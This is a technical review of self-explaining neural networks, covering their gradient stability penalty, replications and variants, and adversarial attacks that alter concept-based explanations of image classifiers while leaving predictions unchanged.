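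SENN is more accurate than logistic regression on COMPAS, which shows that it can fit patterns a fixed linear model misses. But measuring how much the penalty reduces accuracy would require comparing SENN with the same network trained without the penalty. Both models' accuracy is fairly low because the data contain people with identical records and different labels, even after Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed examples that contradicted a majority of at least 80% of their duplicates.

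### The comparison with post-hoc methods

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then estimated the local Lipschitz ratio for SENN and for post-hoc methods such as LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable, but the comparison was uneven in several ways, not all of which favoured SENN.

Because θ(x) is an output of the network, the search for SENN's worst neighbour could follow gradients by backpropagation. The search for every other method used Bayesian optimisation with at most 200 trials, as in the companion paper. A gradient search usually finds worse neighbours than a few hundred trials without gradients, so this difference probably made SENN look less stable relative to the other methods. But a gradient search can also get stuck, and running the same Bayesian search on SENN would have shown whether it had.

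The ratios also had different denominators on images. The change in the explanation was divided by the change in the input for post-hoc methods, but by the change in the concepts for a SENN with learnt concepts. Suppose an input change of 0.1 moves the concepts by 1 and the scores by 1. SENN's ratio is 1, but dividing by the input change would give 10. A more erratic encoder makes the denominator larger, so the scores look steadier. This problem does not arise on tabular data, where the concepts are the inputs.

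Finally, SENN's ratio uses coefficients, while SHAP's uses contributions, which are roughly coefficients multiplied by feature values. In the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, the coefficients never change, so a SENN that learnt it perfectly would have a ratio of zero. SHAP's contribution for x₁ changes by 0.2 when x₁ changes by 0.1, so its ratio is 2, even though both explanations describe the model correctly. Some of SENN's lead over SHAP may therefore come from comparing coefficients with contributions, even on tabular data.

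### What the penalty leaves free

Condition P3 limits the change in the scores to L times the change in the concepts. When h(x) = x, this is a very weak requirement, because L can be any finite size and can differ between inputs. Any smooth function meets it, since its slope near any one input is finite, and so do ordinary networks with ReLU units. A SENN trained without any penalty therefore satisfies P3 on tabular data, even if its scores change a million times as fast as its inputs.

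The penalty is meant to keep the constant small. A made-up example shows that it may fail to. Two features are always equal in the data, such as the same length recorded by two instruments. The network uses the scores

θ(x) = (1 + a(x), 1 − a(x))

where a(x) can be any smooth function. Its output is

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + a(x)(x₁ − x₂)

The gradient of this output is θ(x) + (x₁ − x₂)∇a(x). Subtracting the scores θ(x) leaves (x₁ − x₂)∇a(x), which is zero whenever the two features are equal. They are equal in every training example, so the penalty is zero on all of them, whatever a(x) is.

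Let a(x) be 2cos(100πx₁), which swings from 2 to −2 and back each time x₁ rises by 0.02:

| Input | a(x) | Scores | Products | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.500, 0.500) | 2 | 3, −1 | 1.50, −0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.505, 0.505) | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.505, 0.505 | 1.01 |
| (0.510, 0.510) | −2 | −1, 3 | −0.51, 1.53 | 1.02 |

The output hardly changes between the first and last rows, but the explanation reverses. In the first row, x₁ counts strongly for the prediction and x₂ against it, and in the last row their roles are switched. The scores change by about 5.66 and the input by about 0.014, so the local Lipschitz estimate is at least 400.

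Features in real data are rarely identical, but many are close. If x₁ and x₂ differ by 0.001, the penalty in this example rises to at most about 0.63. At the λ of 0.0002 that gave stable explanations on MNIST, this would add about 0.0001 to the loss, too little to affect training much. The more closely two features agree, the faster their scores can change for the same penalty.

The same formula also fails to stabilize the scores of absent concepts. It multiplies each change in a score by the concept's value, so when hᵢ(x) is zero, the penalty does not limit how fast θᵢ(x) changes. In a table, a column for one category is zero for everyone outside that category. In an image SENN, the sparsity penalty pushes concept values towards zero. An absent concept adds nothing to the prediction, but its score still appears in the explanation and counts towards the stability measure.

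P3 is a stronger condition when the concepts are learnt, but the penalty does not enforce the extra requirement. If two neighbouring images have the same concept values, P3 requires them to have the same scores, because it limits the difference in scores to L times the difference in concept values. The penalty requires only that the output not change between the two images. With both concepts fixed at 0.5, the scores could move from (3, −1) to (−1, 3) and the output would stay at 1.

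Trained networks may not behave this badly. Such swings do not lower the classification loss, and networks often learn smoother functions than they have to. But the examples show that a low penalty is not evidence of stable scores, so anyone who needs stable scores has to measure them.

A much stronger penalty would create a different problem, because it would push the network towards an ordinary linear model. Suppose h(x) = x and the penalty were zero throughout a region around the origin, not merely at the training examples. The gradient would then equal the scores everywhere in the region, so x · ∇f(x) would equal f(x). Along any straight line from the origin, the output would therefore change in proportion to the distance, and the gradient and scores would stay constant. Since all these lines meet at the origin and the scores vary continuously, the scores would be the same throughout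 the region, and the network would be linear there. *CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit for a version of SENN that predicts survival times. A designer who wants more than a linear model must therefore accept a nonzero penalty and some variation in the scores.

### Replications

Other groups have mostly checked SENN's accuracy and whether its explanations make sense. Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam rebuilt the model in 2020. Their replication, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, close to the original results. But enforcing stable explanations reduced accuracy more than the original paper had reported, and the model rarely produced good explanations.

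In a 2024–25 student project at the University of Trento, *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, Gandini and Genoni also reached 98.9% on MNIST. They judged that SENN failed to give meaningful explanations and that LIME and Integrated Gradients did better. They built on the Amsterdam code, so the two results are not fully independent. They assessed intelligibility and faithfulness, not stability.

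A broader test of accuracy comes from Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*. They gave SENN the same encoder as their own model and compared it with a plain classifier built on that encoder. The figures are average accuracies over four runs:

| Data | SENN | Plain classifier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.8% | 99.2% | 0.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.5% | 92.3% | 0.8 |
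| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.3% | 91.5% | 3.2 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 79.3% | 86.7% | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 76.3% | 83.9% | 7.6 |

The loss of accuracy is small for digits and large for sketches and photographs. The gradient penalty can't account for all of it, because SENN also has to compress each image into a few concepts and rebuild the image from them. Still, the result weakens the impression from MNIST that self-explanation barely reduces accuracy.

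Gautam and colleagues nevertheless list SENN as "trustworthy", which they define as being as accurate as a comparable black-box model and giving similar explanations for similar images. In their own results, SENN does not meet the accuracy requirement on three of the five data sets. They did not measure how stable its explanations are.

### Variants that kept the penalty

Several later models kept the gradient penalty. *C-SENN* (2022), an image model, includes it as one term of the loss. Papers on two other variants also report on stability, but neither isolates the effect of the penalty.

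*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* uses a SENN to choose which base stations a phone connects to. The simulation had three phones and three base stations, and the inputs, such as signal strength, served directly as the concepts. A light penalty (λ = 0.001) reduced the return little or not at all. Over 15 episodes, the SENN's mean return was 1.805, against 1.803 for an ordinary network, and its median was 1.807, against 1.890.

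The effect of a stronger penalty is less clear. The paper describes a trade-off in which returns fell as both λ and the estimated Lipschitz constant rose. Taken literally, this means stronger penalties went with less stable networks, the reverse of their purpose, but the wording may be a mistake. The formula given for the estimate also divides the change in the network's output, rather than the change in its scores, by the change in the concepts. Such an estimate would measure how smooth the policy is and could miss unstable scores entirely, as in the example with two equal features, where the output was perfectly smooth.

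CoxSE, a survival model by Alabdallah and colleagues, comes closer to a direct test. Survival analysis estimates how soon an event such as death will occur. The usual Cox model multiplies a baseline risk by e raised to a weighted sum of the features, and CoxSE uses a network to compute those weights separately for each patient. On records of 458,117 cancer patients, CoxSE ranked 84.37% of pairs of patients in the right order of risk, compared with 84.35% for DeepSurv, an ordinary deep survival model, and 80.05% for the linear Cox model.

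To measure stability, Alabdallah and colleagues compared each patient's explanation with those of similar patients in the data. They used the angle between explanations rather than the distance because multiplying all of a Cox model's weights by the same positive number leaves its ranking of patients unchanged. The linear Cox model was the most stable because its weights are the same for every patient. CoxSE was more stable than both DeepSurv explained with SHAP and CoxNAM, which adds up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature.

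Alabdallah and colleagues attribute this advantage to the gradient penalty, but the evidence for that is thin. Cross-validation selected a penalty weight of 0.5 on data from a linear rule, where the penalty doesn't worsen the fit. On the other four data sets, the weight was between 0.000003 and 0.00004. Such small weights may have had little influence, though that depends on the scale of the rest of the loss. The stability comparison also included no CoxSE trained without the penalty, and it compared different kinds of explanation. CoxSE reports weights, while CoxNAM and SHAP report contributions, which change with the feature values even in a linear model. The test would have been fairer if Alabdallah and colleagues had converted CoxSE's weights into contributions, as they do elsewhere in the paper to compare them with SHAP's.

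They also point out that models can rely on different subsets of correlated features and so give different explanations. They were discussing separate models, but the example with two equal features shows that a single network can also switch between subsets from one input to the next.

### Variants that replaced the penalty

Hammer and colleagues replaced the exact gradient with a test on nearby points. For each training example, they picked other examples of the same class, or with similar target values, and created artificial points at random positions on the straight lines between them. They then used the original example's scores as fixed coefficients to predict the network's output at these points. The penalty is the average squared error of these predictions. It needs no second round of differentiation and covers a neighbourhood instead of a single point.

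On the test point described earlier, where the network had put its entire prediction into the intercept, this penalty raised the scores from about zero to 0.656 and 0.913, close to the true effects of 0.667 and 0.905. The prediction error rose only slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0118. On a harder benchmark with a step-like target, the error in the local effects fell from 3.95 to 0.13, compared with 3.20 for LIME and 4.38 for SHAP. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its average over seven real data sets rose from 0.808 to 0.818, though it fell on two of them.

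These results concern whether the scores correctly describe the network's local behaviour, but do not directly measure whether neighbouring inputs get similar scores. The new penalty also has the same limitation as the old one. If two features are equal in every training example, they are also equal at every point between two examples. In the made-up case above, the scores (3, −1) and (−1, 3) therefore both predict the output perfectly at all those points.

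Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, penalised changes in the scores themselves. Their model forecasts several time series at once and uses the scores to judge which series help to predict which others. It replaces the gradient penalty with the average of

‖Ψₜ₊₁ − Ψₜ‖²

where Ψₜ holds all the scores at time t. In this sum, opposite changes do not cancel. If the inputs in the made-up example were consecutive readings, the move from (3, −1) to (−1, 3) would add 4² + 4² = 32 to the sum before averaging. When the penalty is zero, the scores are constant over the training data and the model is a linear one there.

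This works because each moment in a time series has natural neighbours. But the penalty compares moments that are close in time, whether or not their inputs are similar, so two nearly identical inputs from different years may still get different scores. Marcinkevičs and Vogt tested how well the model recovered known relationships between series, and it did about as well as the best alternatives. They did not test how the scores respond to small changes in the input.

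Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) went furthest in *Q-SENN* by making the scores constant. Each concept counts for a class, against it or not at all, with a weight of +1, −1 or 0 up to a common factor. Each class uses about five of 50 learnt concepts. Training computes these weights, fixes them, adjusts the rest of the network to suit them, and repeats the cycle several times. Because the scores no longer depend on the input, their Lipschitz constant is zero and the computationally intensive penalty is unnecessary.

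Constant scores reduced accuracy only slightly, even on large image sets. Q-SENN, built on a standard network called ResNet-50, classified 85.9% of the CUB bird photographs correctly, against 86.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNet the figures were 74.3% and 76.1%. Because the scores no longer depend on the input, any difference between the explanations of two images with the same predicted class comes from the concept values. Norrenbrock and colleagues add no term to the loss that would keep those values steady under small changes to the image.

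## How small input changes alter the concepts of a self-explaining network

SENN's gradient penalty acts on the relevance scores, and no part of the training keeps the concept values stable. Zheng and colleagues altered images of digits so that the concept values resembled those of a different digit, while the predicted label stayed the same and the relevance scores hardly changed.

### Pulling a 9 towards a 2

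Zheng and colleagues trained a SENN with 12 learnt concepts on MNIST, using the original code. In this network, an ordinary 9 and an ordinary 2 have clearly different concept values. The attack takes an image x, such as a 9, and a target image xₜ with another label, such as a 2. It then looks for an altered image x* that minimises

‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖ + λL_y(f(x*), y), over all x* within ε of x

The first term is the distance between the concept values of the altered 9 and those of the 2. The second is the classification error for the original label y, which grows as the network's confidence that the image is a 9 falls. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms and is unrelated to the λ in SENN's training loss. The relevance scores enter only through the output f(x*).

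The search used projected gradient descent (PGD) and could change each pixel by at most 0.3. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the altered image still looks like the original 9, and the network still labels it 9. But its concept values are very different from the original's and close to those of an image of a 2. The researchers worry most about uses such as cancer detection, where a doctor could not tell from the image alone that the explanation was wrong.

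Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a concept value. Suppose that increasing any pixel of a 784-pixel image by 1 moves a concept value by 0.01, up for some pixels and down for others. An attacker can change every pixel by 0.3 in whichever direction raises the concept value, for a total increase of 784 × 0.3 × 0.01, or about 2.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the value by only about 0.08. A network's concepts may therefore look stable under random noise but still be easy to attack.

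To test the attack on the whole test set, Zheng and colleagues compared three distances between concept values:

| Distance | Measured from | Measured to |
|---|---|---|
| Own class | An unaltered digit | The nearest test digit with the same label |
| Other class | An unaltered digit | The nearest test digit with a different label |
| Other class, after the attack | An attacked digit that kept its label | The nearest target with a different label, from 100 random test digits |

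Measured by their concept values, unaltered digits were much closer to their own class than to any other, as they should be if the concepts capture what digits look like. After the attack, digits were generally closer to another class than unaltered digits were to their own. For example, an attacked 9 could be closer to some 2 than a typical 2 is to the most similar other 2.

This comparison does not depend on the scale of the concepts, because multiplying every concept value by ten would make all three distances ten times larger and leave their order unchanged.

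### Why the relevance scores stayed put

Zheng and colleagues had expected the relevance scores to change with the concepts, so that the altered image, which has the features of a 2, would also get the relevance scores of a 2. They were surprised that it didn't, and said this needed further study.

The design of the attack partly explains why the relevance scores differ from those of the 2. The class scores depend only on the concepts h(x) and the relevance scores θ(x), so if both matched those of the 2, the network would label the image a 2. The attack penalises that label, so a search that succeeds in matching the concepts has to leave the relevance scores different.

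The network's design also makes it easy for the concepts h(x) to change while the relevance scores θ(x) stay the same. In the MNIST version of SENN, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compute θ(x) with a separate convolutional network that takes the pixels, not the concept values, as input. A change in h(x) therefore cannot cause a change in θ(x). Condition P3 only limits how much the scores may change, so scores that don't change at all satisfy it.

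The result also suggests that the relevance scores contain much of the information that identifies the digit. The network combined concept values close to those of a 2 with relevance scores close to those of a 9, and still classified the image as a 9. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that they rely mainly on θ for the model's capacity. In the extreme case where every concept value is 1 for every image, each class score would be the sum of that class's relevance scores, and the network would be an ordinary classifier whose concepts contained no information about the image. The autoencoder rules out this extreme because it has to rebuild each image from its concept values, but it does not force the classifier to depend on how those values differ between images.

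One could test this by combining the relevance scores of one unaltered image with the concept values of another and checking which image's label the network predicts. If the prediction nearly always matched the image that supplied the relevance scores, there would be little reason to treat the concepts as the basis for the prediction.

### Why the label survives

A self-explaining network's explanation can change without changing its prediction, because many different sets of concept values give the same sum. *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness* (Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov, 2025) starts from the assumption that a built-in explanation is hard to manipulate because changing it would change the prediction, though it adds that an attack on the input could still get round this difficulty.

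Suppose a network has two concepts, and the relevance scores for "9" are 1 and 1. The concept values (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give "9" a class score of 2. If the scores for "2" are 0.2 and 0.6, the full calculation is as follows:

| Image | Concept values | Products for "9" | Score for "9" | Score for "2" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Attacked | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 9 |

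The first explanation attributes the prediction entirely to the first concept, and the second explanation attributes it entirely to the second concept. The score for "2" has tripled, but "9" still has the highest score.

When a self-explaining network has more concepts than classes and its relevance scores stay fixed, the concept values can change without changing any class score. Each class score is a sum of the concept values weighted by the relevance scores. With 12 concepts and ten classes, keeping every class score fixed imposes ten linear equations on the change in the concept values, so at least 12 − 10 = 2 independent directions of change satisfy them all. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Ten scores have nine independent differences, so at least three independent directions leave every probability unchanged.

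An attacker who only needs to keep the label has much more freedom than one who must keep every class score fixed. The label stays the same as long as the predicted class scores higher than each of the other nine. When its lead is large, the concepts can move some distance in any direction without changing the label. This is true even for networks with fewer concepts than classes, which may have no direction that leaves every score fixed.

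The attack on the 9 probably relied mainly on this slack, because a particular 2 is unlikely to differ from a particular 9 only along the two or three directions that leave the output unchanged. The encoder may also be unable to produce some combinations of concept values from any image close to the original. The equations show only that the final sum does not prevent the concepts from changing.

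### What SENN's own measure misses

SENN's explanations include the concept values, but when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure their stability, they count only the relevance scores and divide by the change in the concepts:

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x*) − θ(x)‖ / ‖h(x*) − h(x)‖, over all x* within ε of x

They chose this denominator because a reader is meant to treat SENN as linear in the concepts, and "nearby" should then mean nearby in concept values. The ratio does answer a sensible question, which is whether two inputs with similar concepts get similar relevance scores. The difficulty is that a large change in the concepts makes it smaller. Suppose an attack moves the relevance scores by 0.01:

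| Change in relevance scores | Change in concept values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.002 |

In the last row, the attack has replaced the concepts, yet the ratio is 500 times better than in the first row. A search for the largest ratio would miss such an image, because it selects neighbours whose scores change while their concepts stay the same. A SENN could therefore do extremely well on this measure and still be very vulnerable to the attack. The ratio is zero at every input when the relevance scores are constant, as in PrototypeDL, a prototype network that Zheng and colleagues also attacked successfully.

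The gradient penalty also fails to limit changes in the concepts, because it is zero whenever the relevance scores are constant, however steep the encoder is. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties that researchers want from explanations, treats this penalty as a measure of complexity, because it indicates how far the network departs from a linear model. Complexity seems a better description than stability, since a model can be exactly linear in its concepts while small input changes alter those concepts sharply.

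One of Agarwal and colleagues' measures divides the change in an explanation by the change in the model's internal representation. There are good reasons to do this for post-hoc explanations. In a SENN, however, the internal representation is half of the explanation, so when it changes more, the measure counts other changes for less, even though the reader sees both.

Replacing the denominator with the change in the input would close the gap only if the numerator also included the concepts. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret. If all 784 pixels of a digit change by 0.3, the Euclidean length of the change is 0.3 × 28, or 8.4. A concept change of 5 divided by 8.4 is about 0.6, which seems small, but a change of 5 might be enough to turn the concepts of a 9 into those of a 2. Comparing the concept change with the distances between natural digits, as Zheng and colleagues did, shows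 whether it is large enough to matter.

### How far the evidence goes

The comparison of distances is fairly strong evidence that the encoder can be fooled, because it was biased against the attack. Each unaltered digit's nearest neighbour came from about 1,000 test digits of its own class, while each attacked digit had at most 100 targets, and more candidates tend to give a smaller minimum distance.

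The attack deliberately moved each digit towards its targets, and the comparison kept only the best result. A 9 that looked somewhat like a 4 may therefore have ended up near a 4. The figures show that an attacker can usually reach the concepts of some digit in another class. They don't show that the attacker can choose which digit or which class, since the change from a 9 to a 2 is a single example.

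Zheng and colleagues also report distributions instead of a success rate, which would require a criterion such as counting an attack as successful when the nearest unaltered digit belongs to another class. Without a success rate, it is unclear how many digits the attack failed on. The comparison includes only altered images that kept their label, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how many lost it or what the final probabilities were. Although the attack favors confidence in the original label, the network may have only narrowly classified some of the altered 9s as 9s.

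The size of the changes is also uncertain, because the paper does not state the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is enough to cover the background in a visible grey pattern, though a person can still read the digit. Mądry and colleagues used the same budget for their attacks on MNIST labels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rescaled their MNIST images by the mean and standard deviation, which stretches the range from black to white to about 3.2. If the attack used images on that scale, 0.3 is only about 9% of the range, which makes the result considerably more serious.

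The experiment covers one kind of SENN on one easy data set. It does not compare networks trained with and without the gradient penalty, so it cannot show whether the penalty affects the concepts' stability. It also does not test random noise, which the earlier arithmetic suggests might have little effect. Zheng and colleagues judged that the new explanation would confuse people, but they did not ask people whether it did.

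The attack does not work on a SENN for tabular data, because the network's concepts are the inputs themselves and so change only as much as the inputs do. Its relevance scores can still be unstable.

### Later attacks on SENN

Few researchers have followed up the attack on SENN itself. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* that nobody had yet shown whether models such as SENN and concept bottleneck models give consistent concepts when an attacker alters the input. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) still describes SENN as enforcing stable explanations under small input changes, then discusses later findings that concept representations can be fragile.

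In 2025, Pepe and colleagues attacked SENN with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient, whereas PGD takes many small ones. They tested a five-concept SENN on 1,000 MNIST images held out from training, attacking each part of the network separately and in pairs. They measured the network's accuracy under attack rather than how much its explanations changed, so their experiment did not repeat the one from 2019.

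With a budget of 25 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 10% of the range, the network was still 97% accurate under the worst of the attacks. Pepe and colleagues compare this with an ordinary convolutional network from another study, whose accuracy fell to 30% at the same budget, but the two networks faced different attacks. An ordinary attack follows the gradient of the classification error back to the pixels. The attacks on SENN's input image instead followed the reconstruction errors of its parts, even when they first used the classification error to choose which concept values or relevance scores to aim for. A direct attack on SENN's label might well have reduced its accuracy more.

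At larger budgets, accuracy fell greatly. For the pairs that included the final summing stage, it was below 10%, the level of guessing, by a budget of 125. These results are weak evidence about small changes because, as Pepe and colleagues point out, a budget of half the range is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

In their attack on the encoder, the encoder's gradient looked like a concept when drawn as an image, so adding it to a digit suggested one particular wrong class. As the allowed change grew, the probability of the runner-up class steadily approached that of the top class. The gradient of the network that computes the relevance scores looked more like noise, and adding it at first reduced the class probabilities fairly evenly. Pepe and colleagues conclude that SENN is more sensitive to changes that resemble a concept than to unstructured ones, which fits with how easily the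 2019 attack changed the concept values.

In another test, the researchers altered the concept values and relevance scores directly, rather than the image. Accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger, but then rose again. At full strength, the attack had reversed both the concept values and the relevance scores, making high values low and low values high. The label can stay the same after this reversal. For example, concept values of 0.9 and 0.1 with relevance scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. After the reversal, the values are 0.1 and 0.9 and the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, which also give 0.74.

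To check this explanation, Pepe and colleagues reversed the concept values alone, and accuracy fell to almost zero at most attack strengths. The correct label therefore depended on both sets of values reversing together. An attacker could reverse the concept values alone only with access to the network's internal values, so this is a much less realistic threat than an altered image. But the test confirms on a trained network that the label can be correct when the explanation is reversed.

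### Is the explanation wrong, or the model?

One could defend SENN by arguing that its explanation was accurate both before and after the attack. The network computed different concept values for the altered 9, and the explanation showed those values. On this view, the attack exposed an unstable model rather than a faulty explanation.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) objects to stability tests in general, because a model may reach the same label for two similar inputs in different ways. Different explanations for those inputs therefore don't necessarily show that the explanation method is unreliable, as testers usually conclude. Sharing a label is weak evidence of shared reasoning, since a classifier with two classes would give both inputs the same label half the time even if its reasoning were random.

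Ju and colleagues tested the idea with a rationale model, which classifies a text using only the words it selects. For SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it selected 20% of the words. They replaced words with synonyms, looking for changes that kept the label but altered the selection as much as possible. When they could replace up to 10% of the words, the new selection shared no words with the original in 31.8% of the sentences, even counting synonyms as the same word. This rose to 50.5% when they could replace up to 20%. They conclude that the network could not have been reasoning in the same way about both versions.

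Selections this small exaggerate the effect somewhat, since 20% of a 20-word sentence is only four words. The selections overlapped more on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the network selected 40% of the words. But they still changed a great deal, so a network can keep its label while changing what it bases the label on.

*ExSum* (2022) illustrates the same conflict with a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the first question is whether the second feature is above 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, and the tree may then use entirely different features for each. Correct explanations for the two inputs have to differ, even though the inputs are almost identical.

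With a post-hoc method, it is often hard to tell whether the model or the explanation has changed. In an appendix to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive to small input changes than the model is, it must be unfaithful somewhere nearby, meaning that it predicts the model's behaviour badly there. The gap between the two sensitivities sets a lower bound on the worst error.

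That argument does not show that SENN's explanations are unfaithful, at least when faithfulness means predicting the effect of removing a concept. Setting one concept's relevance score to zero lowers the class score by exactly θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), the product of the two numbers the explanation gives for that concept. This holds for both the original image of a 9 and the attacked one. In the example with two concepts, removing the first concept lowers the class score by 2 points for the original image and by nothing for the attacked image, and both explanations predict this correctly. The attack left the class score at 2, but it changed the effect of removing a concept as much as it changed the explanation.

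The explanation does match the computation, as the defence says, but this helps SENN less than it seems to, because the explanation and the model are the same thing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola criticised existing methods for giving unstable explanations even of stable models, and proposed a new class of models as the remedy. If the instability now comes from the model, the remedy is causing the problem it was meant to fix. A LIME user who gets unstable explanations can at least try another method on the same model.

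The defence also covers only part of what a reader takes from the explanation. Suppose Concept 4 stands for the curves of a 2, and the explanation of the attacked 9 shows a high value for it. The reader will correctly conclude that the network used a high value for Concept 4, but will also wrongly conclude that the image contains the curves of a 2. The pictures that SENN shows next to each concept encourage this second conclusion. In this sense the encoder has made a mistake, much as a classifier does when an attack changes its label, and the explanation repeats the mistake.

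### What the explanation is for

Whether this instability matters depends on what the explanation is for. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, distinguishes debugging a model from learning about the world. The attacked 9's explanation is what a developer needs for debugging, because it shows that the encoder represented the image incorrectly, but it misleads someone who wants to know what distinguishes a 9.

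Hancox-Li (2020) develops the second half of this distinction in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*. When a result survives changes in method or data, scientists have long taken that as a sign that the result is real. Hancox-Li argues that explanations meant to reveal real patterns should meet the same standard. The paper gives three reasons to worry about unstable explanations from LIME and SHAP, and these reasons apply to SENN to different degrees.

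Measurements are never exact, so an explanation should not depend on differences smaller than the measurement error. The attack on the 9 is limited evidence that SENN fails this standard, because measurement error is mostly random and the attack was not. A test with random noise would be needed to show how often ordinary errors change SENN's concepts.

Hancox-Li also points out that a user of LIME who gets two conflicting explanations cannot look inside the original model to see which is right. SENN does not have this problem, because each explanation shows the numbers that the network used.

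The last worry is that an explanation that changes sharply between similar inputs probably does not reflect the world, since similar things usually have similar explanations. This worry applies fully to SENN, because a 9 does not acquire the curves of a 2 when its pixels change slightly.

Hancox-Li partly disagrees with the 2018 remark about debugging. An unstable explanation is good enough for checking that the model's arithmetic works as expected. But developers also debug to improve a model, by choosing better features or collecting more data, and for that they need to know which patterns are real. A developer who saw only the explanation of the attacked 9 might decide that the network needed more examples of 9s and 2s. The developer would also need the explanation of the unaltered image to see the actual problem, which is that the network's concepts respond to faint patterns no person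 would notice.

Hancox-Li notes that people affected by a decision tend to hear an explanation of it as a justification, particularly when the decision goes against them. If a slightly different input would have led to the same decision with different stated reasons, presenting one set of reasons as the justification is misleading, even when it describes the computation correctly.

*ExSum* also replies that an erratic model is harder to understand, because what a reader learns from one input doesn't help with the next. This reply applies even when nobody cares about the outside world. The decision tree changes abruptly but isn't erratic in this sense, because its threshold of 3 applies to every input, and a reader who knows it can predict when the explanation will change. The attack on SENN reveals no such rule that a person could learn.

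### Stability at the expense of faithfulness

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that if stability and faithfulness conflict, the right balance depends on the task. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* recommends making explanations as stable as possible while keeping faithfulness at or above a set minimum. Without that minimum, the explanation would ignore small input changes even when they changed the prediction.

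*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that looking for stable interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. That may be true when there are several possible explanations and nobody knows which is right. The argument is weaker for a SENN, because the reader already has the numbers that produced the output.

*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves that how stable an explanation can be depends on how stable the model is. A stable model's explanations are stable without any loss of faithfulness. For an unstable model, smoothing makes the explanations more stable but may make them less faithful to the model. The paper proves this trade-off for SmoothGrad and supports its theory with experiments on six explanation methods.

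A self-explaining neural network (SENN) is defined by explanations that include the concept values it predicts from. If its developer instead showed users the average concept values of many noisy copies of an image, while the network still predicted from the original values, the explanation would be more stable. But it would in effect be post hoc, because it would no longer contain the numbers behind the prediction. If the network also predicted from the averages, the explanation would stay faithful, but the developer would have changed the model.

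A SENN's explanations can change even when its output is stable. In the example with two concepts, the score for "9" was 2 before and after the attack, but the concept values swapped. Most post-hoc methods derive their explanations from the output, so smoothing the output tends to stabilize them. This may not work for a SENN, because it computes its concept values at an earlier stage. The encoder itself has to be stable, and Zheng and colleagues concluded by proposing that designers train it for stability.

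## Networks that explain by comparison with stored examples

Most prototype networks use the same relevance scores for every input. The explanations for two images with the same predicted label can therefore differ only in their concept values, which measure how close each image is to each stored example. The stability of these explanations depends on the encoder, which SENN's training does not stabilize.

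### An attack on PrototypeDL

Li and colleagues introduced PrototypeDL in 2018. Its encoder turns an image into a short code, and the network measures the distance from this code to each of its prototypes, which are codes learnt in training. A decoder can turn each prototype back into an image, so a reader can see that one prototype is a 2 and another a 7. The distances are the concept values, h(x), and a final layer multiplies them by fixed weights to compute a score for each digit.

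Because these weights are fixed, PrototypeDL gets a perfect zero on SENN's stability ratio, but Zheng and colleagues changed its explanations anyway.

They trained a PrototypeDL with 15 prototypes on MNIST. For nearly every unaltered test image, the prototypes of the correct digit were closer overall than those of any other digit. The attack used projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 0.3 to maximise

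D(x*, y) − λR(x*, y) − ξL_y(f(x*), y) − α‖h(x*)‖

D is the root-mean-square distance from the altered image x* to the prototypes of its own label y, and R is the same average distance to all the other prototypes. Maximising the difference moves the image away from its own digit's prototypes and towards the rest. L_y is the classification error, which the search keeps low so that the label does not change. Zheng and colleagues added the last term, which discourages large distances in general, because the resulting examples did better under manual inspection.

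One of their examples is an image of a 2. These are its distances to six of the 15 prototypes:

| Prototype | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 | 0.23 | 1.29 |
| Another 2 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| A 0 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| A 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| A 4 | 2.21 | 1.19 |
| An 8 | 1.28 | 1.63 |

The network still labels the image 2, but the nearest prototype is now a 0. A reader would conclude that the network called the image a 2 because it resembles a 0. The attack also made the nearest prototype a wrong digit for images of a 3, an 8 and a 5.

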